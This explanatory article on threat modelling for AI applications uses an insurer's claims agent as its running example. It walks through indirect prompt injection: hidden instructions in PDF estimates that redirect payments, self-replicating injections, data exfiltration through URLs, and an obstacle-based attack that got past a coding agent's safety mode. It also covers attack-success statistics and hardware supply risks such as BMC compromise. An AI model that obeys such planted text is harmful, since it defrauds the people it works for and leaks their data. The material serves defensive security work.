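# Threat modelling for AI systems across hardware supply and prompt attacks

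## What a threat model is and where chips and prompts sit in an AI system

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could harm a system and what its builders should do about it, preferably before the system goes into use. A threat model is the resulting structured account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by which routes, and how the defenders will respond to each route. Engineers at Microsoft were doing this for ordinary software around 1999. AI applications complicate the work in two ways. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a stranger's words can change what the application does. The model also runs on specialised chips that the application's owner almost never makes and often does not own, inside servers that depend on further suppliers. An attacker can use either the text or the hardware, and no established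 method covers both.

### The four questions

Suppose an insurer runs a claims agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The agent reads emailed claims, queries customer records and can issue small payments. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of four questions that would organise a threat model of this agent.

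The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the information that moves between them. Across some of the arrows they mark trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties or components that should not fully trust each other. For example, there is a trust boundary between the public's email and the insurer's software.

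The next question is "What can go wrong?" According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a useful answer names the attacker, any preconditions, the attacker's actions and their effect on people and assets. For the claims agent, one answer might be that a claimant who can email the insurer hides an instruction in an attachment and receives a payment nobody approved.

The third question, "What are we going to do about it?", allows for more than a technical fix. The insurer could lower the agent's payment limit, remove the payment tool, accept some losses, or shift them to a supplier by contract. Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the exercise found the threats that matter and whether it was worth the time. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, Shostack and other practitioners ask about a "good enough"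 job instead. Shostack finds that wording helpful for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from measures of success that take longer to appear, such as less severe findings in later security tests.

### STRIDE

Many teams approach the second question with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat. For each element in the diagram, the analyst considers whether any of the six applies.

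| Category | What the attacker does | Example in an AI application |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | A reseller passes off a cheaper model as the one the insurer ordered |
| Tampering | Changes data without authority | Someone alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour |
| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | A claimant denies sending the email that led to a payment, and the logs do not connect the two |
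| Information disclosure | Leaks data to people who have no right to it | Another customer of a shared service infers parts of the insurer's prompts from response times |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Oversized attachments tie up the model with expensive processing |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that nobody granted | Text in an email makes the agent issue a payment that its sender could not have ordered |

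STRIDE's categories describe attacks on chips about as well as attacks through text, so they make a reasonable common vocabulary. Prompt injection, which hijacks a model through the text it reads, fits them less neatly. An early article by Sophos, a security company, classifies it as both spoofing and tampering, while the last row of the table lists it as elevation of privilege. *ASTRIDE* (2025), an automated threat-modelling platform for AI agents, adds a seventh category for attacks of this kind. Finding a threat matters more than classifying it, and Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker.

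### The path of a request

A claimant emails the insurer about a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's estimate as a PDF. The insurer doesn't control what the claimant or the plumber writes.

The insurer's program then assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive for this request. It joins the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) to the email, the text of the PDF, the customer's record and any results from earlier steps. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this assembly as a separate security boundary because unstated assumptions about what to trust build up there. The result is one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works on. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for models sold as services, points out that current models have no mechanism to enforce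 the priority of the developers' tokens over a stranger's.

The context next passes through an interface that checks who is calling, limits the rate of requests and counts tokens for billing. Serving software then queues the request and runs it in a batch with others, often from other customers. Accelerators, usually GPUs, hold the model's weights in memory and perform its calculations. The weights come from whichever company trained the model.

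The server around the accelerator involves several more suppliers. The accelerator sits with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and these devices run firmware, low-level software that works before or beneath the operating system. Most such servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when it is off. One company may design the accelerator, a second build the server and a third write the BMC's firmware.

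The accelerators return new tokens, which the insurer's program treats as either a reply to the claimant or a tool call, a structured request to look up a record or make a payment. The program carries out any tool call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, and this loop may repeat several times for one claim. Inserting text into the PDF and altering the weights in the accelerator's memory are attacks at opposite ends of this path, but either could change the same payment.

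### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Attacks through text come in two kinds, prompt injection and jailbreaks, which people often confuse, as Willison (2024) complained. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The injection is indirect when the text is inside material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid.

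It would be a jailbreak if an employee of the insurer got the claims agent to explain how to stage a convincing car accident, and indirect prompt injection if a claimant's attachment led the agent to send money. The injection need not make the model break any rule its maker taught it, because the insurer built the agent to pay claims, so a model that refuses every harmful question could still be vulnerable to it.

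Definitions of "jailbreak" vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks among direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection but allows that a jailbreak can be a form of prompt injection or the aim of one. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, has a broader definition that includes changing a model's weights or safety mechanisms, so some hardware attacks would count as jailbreaks. The narrower sense is more useful for threat modelling because it identifies the attacker's route, and so who was in a position to block it.

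### Three versions of the claims agent

Who controls the lower part of the path depends on how the insurer obtains the model. It might buy access from a provider through a public API. It might load a model it chooses onto accelerators that it rents from a cloud company and shares with other customers. Or it might buy servers and run the model on them.

| Part of the system | Public API | Rented shared accelerators | Own servers |
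|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, payment limits | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Choice and storage of weights | Provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Serving software | Provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Accelerators and servers | Provider or its cloud supplier | Cloud company | Insurer |
| Firmware updates | Provider or its cloud supplier | Cloud company | Insurer, once the makers publish them |
| Who else uses the machines | Provider's other customers | Cloud company's other customers | Nobody outside the insurer |

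The top row is the same in all three versions because buying servers does not stop an email with a hidden instruction from reaching the model's context.

Using the public API leaves the insurer with the least hardware to maintain and the fewest ways to check the provider's hardware. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that a customer needs the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider. The insurer must therefore rely on contracts, audits and whatever evidence the provider chooses to supply.

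Private deployment is common in finance, healthcare and government, according to the same review. It gives the insurer far more control, but the insurer still needs suppliers for the packaged model, the accelerators, their firmware and replacements for failed boards. NVIDIA advertises its packaged models for on-premises use as having "no external dependencies", but that can be true only of the running service.

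### Two meanings of hardware supply dependency

This reliance on outside parties for chips, servers and firmware is a hardware supply dependency, and it can hurt the insurer in two ways. A part may be compromised, such as a counterfeit chip, a board altered in transit, or firmware with a backdoor. Or the part may stop arriving because of a shortage, an export restriction, or a manufacturer that closes or ends support.

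A corrupted part is hard to detect because it can keep working for months while it leaks customer records or skews decisions. With an undelivered part, the difficulty is finding a replacement. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a machine is running the expected hardware, firmware and software, helps with corruption but not with shortages. A second supplier or a stock of spares helps mostly with shortages. Each problem can also make the other worse. An insurer that cannot get accelerators from authorised sellers may turn to a broker, where the risk of counterfeits is higher. An insurer that suspects a server is corrupted will hesitate to unplug it if no replacement is due until spring.

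In the public API version, an interruption would take a different form, perhaps rationed capacity, a price rise or the withdrawal of a model, but the claims would still accumulate.

STRIDE's tampering category covers corruption well enough. No category naturally fits a delivery that never arrives, because Microsoft defines denial of service as crashing or overloading a system, and a shortage need not involve an attacker. The same Microsoft guidance separately includes a question about what happens if components the system relies on "become unavailable", but a team that uses only the six STRIDE categories may miss it.

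### Who looks after which part

In most large organisations, different people are responsible for the two ends of the path. Application security engineers review the agent's code, prompts and tools. Procurement staff choose suppliers and negotiate contracts, and infrastructure staff install the servers and update the firmware. Shostack considers some division like this sensible. In his example, one team builds a mobile app and another builds the servers behind it. Each team can best deal with threats to its own part, and ideally the two then share their findings.

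Published threat models suggest that analyses of AI applications tend to stop short of the hardware. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a system much like the claims agent: a German firm's software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments with models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and writes market reports. They applied three methods designed for AI systems and checked the results against an industry list of ten leading risks. Two of the methods identified prompt injection, but none identified supply-chain vulnerabilities, which in this study mainly meant those in software such as third-party libraries. Part of the reason is that the study covered only the AI-assisted processes and the data flowing in and out of them, and a single case proves little about others. Still, two other 2026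 papers give chips and firmware no place of their own. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, a healthcare case, divides its system into eight zones and assumes that traffic within a zone is secure. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* examines five components of a model that uses tools. NIST's discussion of AI supply chains concentrates on data, models and plugins.

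Infrastructure teams can miss attacks too. NVIDIA acknowledges that baseboard management controllers (BMCs) often run outside traditional security monitoring and that an intruder there can be difficult or impossible to detect. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes work by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, on how a compromise at this level could affect a model's reasoning without the usual controls detecting it. Filtering incoming text would not have prevented the failure in a University of Toronto experiment, cited in *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), in which one changed bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

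The claims agent will likely end up with two threat models that each look complete. The application team assumes that the accelerators compute correctly and concentrates on emails and payment limits. The infrastructure team sees one more server running a language model and patches it on the usual schedule, unaware that its software can pay people. If the agent begins approving odd claims, the application team will probably search the emails for hidden instructions, and nobody will think to examine the firmware. Developers at the firm that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied said they would need clear ownership, among other things, before adopting any of the methods.

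The insurer's teams could close much of the gap by exchanging a few facts. Infrastructure staff need to know which servers run software that can move money. The agent's developers need to know who could change the model, or read its memory, without touching the application. Procurement needs to hear from both how long the insurer could handle claims by hand if accelerator deliveries stopped. A single enormous diagram is probably not the remedy, because Shostack cautions that as the view widens, the people in the room can act on a smaller share of the findings.

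## How instructions hidden in prompts take over an AI application

Because the claims agent's model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, a sentence in the plumber's estimate can affect its output as much as a sentence in the system prompt. Developers can put labels around the outside material, and the model's maker can train the model to give labelled material less weight. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in that material.

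### Why the fix for databases does not work here

Databases had a similar problem nearly thirty years ago. In an SQL injection attack (SQL is the usual language for database queries), a visitor types commands into a web form and the website pastes them into its own query. Programmers found a reliable fix, the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine never treats that text as a command.

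David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison gives developers false hope. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it can't keep the email separate from its instructions. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fix them completely.

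Applications with several stages are also vulnerable because each stage accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. Schwarz (2025) calls this trust inheritance in *Unvalidated Trust*. Suppose the insurer uses one model to summarise the email and another to decide on payment. The second model receives a summary from the insurer's own software, with no record of which words came from the claimant. Text extracted from a scanned image or retrieved from a cache loses its origin in the same way. Schwarz catalogued 41 such patterns by testing four models in August and September 2025. He used text-only sessions without tools, and all four models are now old, so the catalogue is more useful for deciding where to put checks than for estimating how often failures occur.

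### An attack on the claims agent

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides this kind of attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It adds a loop for attackers who use one success to reach the next target. The framework is named after the Cyber Kill Chain, an older framework that divides ordinary intrusions into stages.

The attacker first submits a few claims that look honest. The attacker learns from the replies that software reads the attachments and that the insurer pays small claims within minutes. An error message might also name the tool that failed. At this stage, the insurer can hinder the attacker by removing such details from its replies and watching for accounts that seem to be experimenting.

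The attacker then adds an instruction to a plumber's estimate, perhaps in characters that a computer reads but a screen does not display. The insurer's program extracts the text and puts it in the model's context with the customer's record. An ordinary security tool would not flag any of these steps, because anyone may email the insurer and the PDF contains no malware. Removing invisible characters before the model reads the text is easy and worth doing, but it does not stop an instruction written in visible text.

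The attack becomes active when the model processes the planted text. If it works, then instead of assessing the claim, the model may treat it as approved and direct the money to an account named in the estimate. The model produces a correctly formed payment request, and the insurer's program passes it on. The request carries the insurer's own credentials, a real claim number and an amount below the limit, so the payment system accepts it and pays, even though the attacker never broke into any system.

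The attacker may get only one small payment from that email. But if the agent also writes "estimate verified" in the customer's file, later runs will read the note as the insurer's own data, and the attacker's influence will outlast the email. The injection could also spread to other agents. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that an automated attacker at OpenAI found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, like a computer worm. OpenAI saw this only with simulated tools, but an insurer whose agent exchanges emails with a repair firm's agent still has reason to take the risk seriously.

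In NVIDIA's worked example, an attacker steals company data by posting a message with hidden text on a developer forum. The company's question-answering system copies the forum into its database. Later, an employee asks an ordinary question about a related subject. The system retrieves the poisoned post along with internal documents, and the model encodes those documents into a web address in its answer. After the model has finished, the employee's browser displays the answer and contacts that address, which sends the data to the attacker.

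To prevent this, the company could have cleaned the forum posts on arrival, processed them in a separate model call from the internal documents, removed web addresses from answers, or limited which sites the browser could contact. The last two would have worked even after the hijack succeeded. NVIDIA gives no measurements of how much each defence helps, but the exercise is useful because it makes a team look for controls on the model's output as well as its input.

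### What decides the damage

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same hidden sentence can be harmless in a chatbot with no tools and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The damage depends on whether the application reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can act or send information out.

| What the agent can do | Worst result of an instruction hidden in a claim |
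|---|---|
| Summarise the email for an employee | A misleading summary |
| Also look up any customer | A misleading summary that contains other people's data |
| Also send email | Other customers' data reaches the attacker |
| Also issue payments | The attacker receives money, up to whatever limits the payment system enforces |

Stealing data takes all three properties, but payment fraud needs only untrusted content and the ability to act, so an insurer that locks down its customer records has done little to prevent fraud. Developers also tend to define sending data too narrowly. In NVIDIA's example, the application had no email tool, but displaying a web address was enough to send data out.

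For a system that uses tools, David C advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to those tools. The insurer's developers should therefore ask what a stranger could do with the customer search and the payment tool. If the search accepts any name, the stranger could read anyone's file. If the payment tool accepts any account number, the stranger could send money to their own account. These are ordinary questions about access control, and the developers can answer them without knowing how language models work.

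The threat also grows with the number of potential victims, because an attacker can reuse the same text. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. Anthropic treats every web page an agent visits as a possible route of attack.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in mid-2025. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes how an email with hidden text could make the assistant send out confidential data while it worked in the background. The user didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Copilot had all three properties above, as almost any useful office assistant does.

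A year later the same kind of leak appeared in a consumer product. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), hidden instructions made the Grok chatbot reveal users' full chat histories, again without the user clicking anything. A full history includes any medical, legal or financial questions the user has asked. Adversa sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming results.

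In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. The flaws were in how the framework connected a model's output to software tools, and they allowed an injection to run unauthorised code, as Cross explains in the same article. That is considerably worse than a bad payment, because code running on a server can give an attacker access to the underlying machines. A team can also choose a robust model and still be exposed by the program around it.

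The most recent case is unusual because a large supplier used the technique on AI agents that came to its service. Alibaba Cloud had been sending them prompts that asked for local data and for their operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company described this as part of its measures against abuse and says it will stop. If the claims agent consults an outside service to check an address or a repair price, the reply is also untrusted content, however respectable the company that sends it.

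Criminals are also developing tools to use against agents, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Most of the public evidence still comes from researchers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser extension and an agent's stored memory.

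### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A rate means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adjust to the target. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually full figures. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the attacks for the first three tests below. "Safeguards" here means protections aimed specifically at injection.

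| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
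| Controlling a screen, 14 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

One model's score therefore ranged from almost zero to more than half, depending on the test. On the mixed tasks, the strongest rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, let through 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others let through between 24% and 53%.

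The high coding figure comes from a new version of Gray Swan's attacking program, which was trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The previous version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against the same model. Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is a fair point, and it partly applies to the insurer. A fraudster can't practise on a copy of the claims agent, but can submit claims under many names and learn something from each reply.

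In the strong coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a separate Anthropic filter flags a request as related to hacking. About 64% of requests went to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter meant to catch hacking requests had therefore sent work to a model more vulnerable to hidden instructions. Customers get the filter and both models together, so the combined success rate is the relevant figure.

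Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's rate as 4.7% for a single attempt. The formula therefore predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts evidently aren't independent. Some scenarios fail after a few attempts while others withstand many, so a defender gains more from finding and removing the weak cases than from slightly lowering the average success rate.

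There is less published evidence for OpenAI's models. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attempts, failing about once in 35 tries, compared with 99.99% of direct attempts by a user. The indirect figure comes from an outside blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, with no count of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect attacks in an earlier model. The gap is a concern for the insurer because its agent mostly reads other people's documents.

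An attack success rate of zero needs even more careful interpretation. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm tried 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attacks worked. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular target and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. His website presented a series of ordinary obstacles, without ever telling the agent to do anything harmful. While getting round them, the agent wrote a small program that picked up one of the attacker's files. A test built from known malicious instructions would not have included an attack like this.

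PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, also produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works in AI security and benefits from such findings, but long tasks with real documents are closer to claims handling than most tests.

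### What each defence guarantees and costs

Training a model to resist injection requires the least work from the insurer, because the model's maker does the training. The maker can teach the model which sources to prioritize, or generate many attacks and train the model on them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against versions of itself or another opponent that is also learning. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored at the top of the commonly used robustness tests, so it could no longer learn much from them.

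Training makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the next malicious email. The insurer also can't assume that a larger or newer model is safer. In the strong coding test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19.47% against the smaller Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is in some respects more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. The insurer would have to repeat its own tests whenever the model changed, and a provider may change it on its own schedule.

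Detection uses another program to look for attacks on the model. Anthropic has one set of detectors that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. Together they stopped every attack in the browsing test. In the strong coding test, the detectors alone cut successful attacks by more than three quarters.

Simple detectors do much worse. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such a filter would also annoy honest customers by blocking normal messages, such as "Please ignore my previous estimate" sent to an insurer. Rehberger's attack is harder for detectors of incoming text to catch, because there was no malicious instruction to find.

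The main ongoing drawback of detection is false alarms. Reco, a security company, compared Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under attack and found almost identical safety scores. Opus usually explained why it was declining, while Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, against 1% for Opus. An empty response is safe because no money moves, but a customer with a burst pipe is still waiting, and the employee who picks up the claim doesn't know why the agent stopped. Detection can also warn the insurer that someone is attempting an attack. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so David C recommends logging model inputs and outputs and investigating failed tool calls, which may be early attempts.

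A stronger approach separates trusted from untrusted data, so that outside text never reaches the part of the system that decides what to do. The usual example is CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside documents and returns particular values, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks which values came from outside, and checks each tool call against the developers' rules.

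In the claims agent, the fixed program might read the amount from the estimate, check it against the policy, and pay the account already on file. A hidden instruction in the estimate can't add a step or choose a different account, but it can still make the second model return a false amount, much as a forged estimate can deceive a human clerk. The guarantee covers which actions happen and where data may go, not whether the document's contents are true, and it depends on the rules being right.

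This approach reduces flexibility. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and the system must be able to plan the job before it reads the documents. It suits routine claims but not a letter that says "please deal with the enclosed", because the plan then depends on what the enclosure is. Later work by some of the same researchers, which David C also recommends, sets out different architectures for different situations. NVIDIA suggests a simpler, related approach, which is to process public and internal material in separate model calls. This keeps secrets away from a hijacked call, but combining the results needs care. Schwarz proposes labelling every piece of context with its origin and running checks before the system makes a plan, calls a tool or writes to memory. His full design, Countermind, had not been tested experimentally when he published it.

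Limiting permissions helps protect an application even if the model is completely fooled. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a claimant can submit a claim and ask about their own policy, so an agent reading the claimant's email should be able to do only those things. A separate component that has never seen the email should make the payment.

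If the insurer won't go that far, it can still set limits in the payment system. With a cap of £200 per payment, one successful email costs at most £200. But the attacker can send the email five hundred times, so the insurer also needs a daily cap across all claims, and a rule that money goes only to accounts verified some other way. Unlike a detection rate, these limits don't depend on how clever the attacker is, provided the software enforces them regardless of the model's output. The drawback is that the insurer can automate less, and honest customers with larger or more unusual claims will wait longer.

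The value of human approval as a last resort depends on what the reviewer sees. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, a hijacked agent can use it to justify its own payment. The reviewer should see the original estimate, the amount and the destination account, all drawn from the source systems. Volume is also a problem, because someone who approves three hundred routine payments a day will probably stop reading them. Claude Code used to ask users before running commands, but its default since mid-August 2026 has been an automatic check, according to Heaton. The insurer would do better to save human approval for unusual actions, such as a first payment to a new account, and rely on fixed limits for the rest.

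### Can anyone remove the flaw?

David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI conceded much the same that month. About seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it controlled a screen succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's current screen-control test also has 14. If the tests are comparable, Fable 5.1's result of 2 out of 14 is a large improvement in about seven months.

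VentureBeat's figure for Opus 4.6 in a coding environment was zero successful attacks in 200 attempts. By September, a better attacking program was succeeding in nine out of ten attempts against its successor, Opus 5. With safeguards switched on, the program still broke each of the 40 scenarios at least once. Scores also depend on the test. At launch, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's mixed benchmark. Anthropic's later card lists the same model at 4.8%, after Gray Swan's set of attacks had grown by several hundred and the testing arrangements had changed. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

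These findings are compatible with David C's view, which is about guarantees. A lower success rate doesn't create a boundary inside the model, and an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. Designs that do offer a guarantee, such as CaMeL and fixed payment limits, do so by moving the decision out of the model, as he recommends. A model that resisted attackers for years while they were free to adapt to it would be convincing evidence against his view, but no current test runs for that long.

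The seriousness of this risk depends on the stakes. Suppose one malicious email in a thousand succeeds, as in the best single-attempt figure above. A fraudster who sends 2,000 emails can expect about two payments, or £400 under the insurer's cap, and 2,000 unusual claims would be hard to miss. The insurer could reasonably accept that risk. If the system could settle claims of £50,000, the expected loss from the same number of emails at the same success rate would be £100,000. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for such cases.

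## What can go wrong in the supply of AI hardware and firmware

A £200 cap on payments works only if the computer enforcing it runs the software the insurer installed. Each machine in an AI data centre contains dozens of components and thousands of program files, according to the firmware security company Eclypsium. The insurer makes none of those components and writes almost none of those files, and some suppliers can still change the firmware years after delivery.

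### From chip design to resale

A company such as NVIDIA designs an accelerator and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. A packaging plant joins the chip to its memory. An assembler mounts the packaged chip in a server beside a baseboard management controller (BMC), and a carrier delivers the server. Installers connect it, administrators update its firmware for some years, and then the owner sells or rents it to someone else.

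| Stage | What someone could alter | Who could do it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuit, or a ready-made block licensed from another firm | An employee or a supplier of design blocks | Design review and simulation, unless the change stays dormant in tests |
| Fabrication | The circuit's physical layout | Foundry staff | Microscopic comparison of sample chips with the design, which destroys the samples |
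| Packaging | The chip's markings, its memory, or the secret keys stored in it | Packaging staff or a counterfeiter | X-rays, electrical tests, the manufacturer's records of keys |
| Assembly | Boards, network cards, the first firmware | The assembler or a parts broker | A check of parts and firmware against the manufacturer's list |
| Shipping | Any part that a person can swap or reprogram | A thief, a carrier's employee, an intelligence agency | Broken seals, or the same check on arrival |
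| Installation | Accounts, passwords, network connections, startup settings | An installer or contractor | An audit of the settings |
| Updates | The firmware of any device | Anyone who controls the supplier's signing key or the server's BMC | Signature checks and attestation |
| Resale and reuse | Firmware and leftover accounts | The previous owner or tenant, or a refurbisher | Attestation, or fresh firmware written from outside the machine |

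An attacker in the first three stages could affect thousands of customers but would struggle to choose which ones. Getting into a foundry also takes money and patience that few attackers besides governments have. A fraudster who wants this insurer's money would do better to attack the last three stages, where a forgotten password may be enough to get in.

There is good evidence of carelessness at those stages. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk on BMCs, Moore (2026) reports collecting serial numbers and matching administrator passwords from photographs of labels, many of them in listings for used servers. He also found 694 HPE servers, at 84 organisations, whose BMCs still had their factory-set passwords. Reuse creates a similar problem for rented machines. Eclypsium's Cloudborne research, which Moore mentions, showed in 2019 that one tenant's changes to a BMC's firmware could remain for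 the next tenant.

### Counterfeits and backdoors

Courts have dealt with counterfeit hardware for years. In 2024 a US judge sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which ended up in military systems. Most of the fakes were older or cheaper devices that counterfeiters in China had altered to pass as new. The counterfeiters did it for money, and the usual harm was that the devices failed.

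The public evidence on counterfeit AI accelerators is thinner. Osborne lists counterfeit chips among the reasons for AI security teams to examine the layers beneath the software. Eclypsium warns that AI servers sometimes arrive with counterfeit or tampered parts, but it sells a way to detect them. The risk is still plausible because accelerators are expensive and scarce, qualities that attract counterfeiters to other goods.

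Besides failing, a counterfeit part could be used to attack the server. The BMC requests and processes descriptions from each power supply, network card and accelerator on the server's management bus. Moore points out that nothing on this route authenticates the device that replies. A counterfeit or second-hand card could therefore send the BMC malformed data from inside the server, where no firewall would inspect it.

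Chips can also contain deliberate backdoors. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan made a processor with a tiny extra circuit that gave an attacker full privileges after a rare sequence of operations. They argued that one person at a foundry could add such a circuit and that ordinary testing would probably miss it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor of this kind in a commercial accelerator.

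The best-known allegations remain unproven. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and no one has publicly shown such a board. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and NVIDIA denied the chip had any. The evidence for tampering in transit is stronger. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe US intelligence staff opening parcels of network equipment, installing implants and sending the parcels on.

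An insurer can't inspect the inside of a chip, but a state with a secret backdoor is unlikely to risk exposing it to get at property claims. Buying from authorised sellers and checking the parts on arrival deals with the cases that have actually happened, though a defence ministry would have reason to go further.

### What a baseboard management controller can reach

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and network address. It starts as soon as the server is plugged in, before any of the server's main software. A single administrator login to the BMC gives control of the server's keyboard, screen, power, boot disk and firmware updates. Some BMCs can also read the server's memory directly. Moore cites French researchers who in 2019 used an HPE controller to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

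An intruder who controlled the baseboard management controller (BMC) of the insurer's server could start the machine from another disk and copy the customer records or the model's weights, unless the insurer had encrypted them. The intruder could also replace the payment-checking software before it runs.

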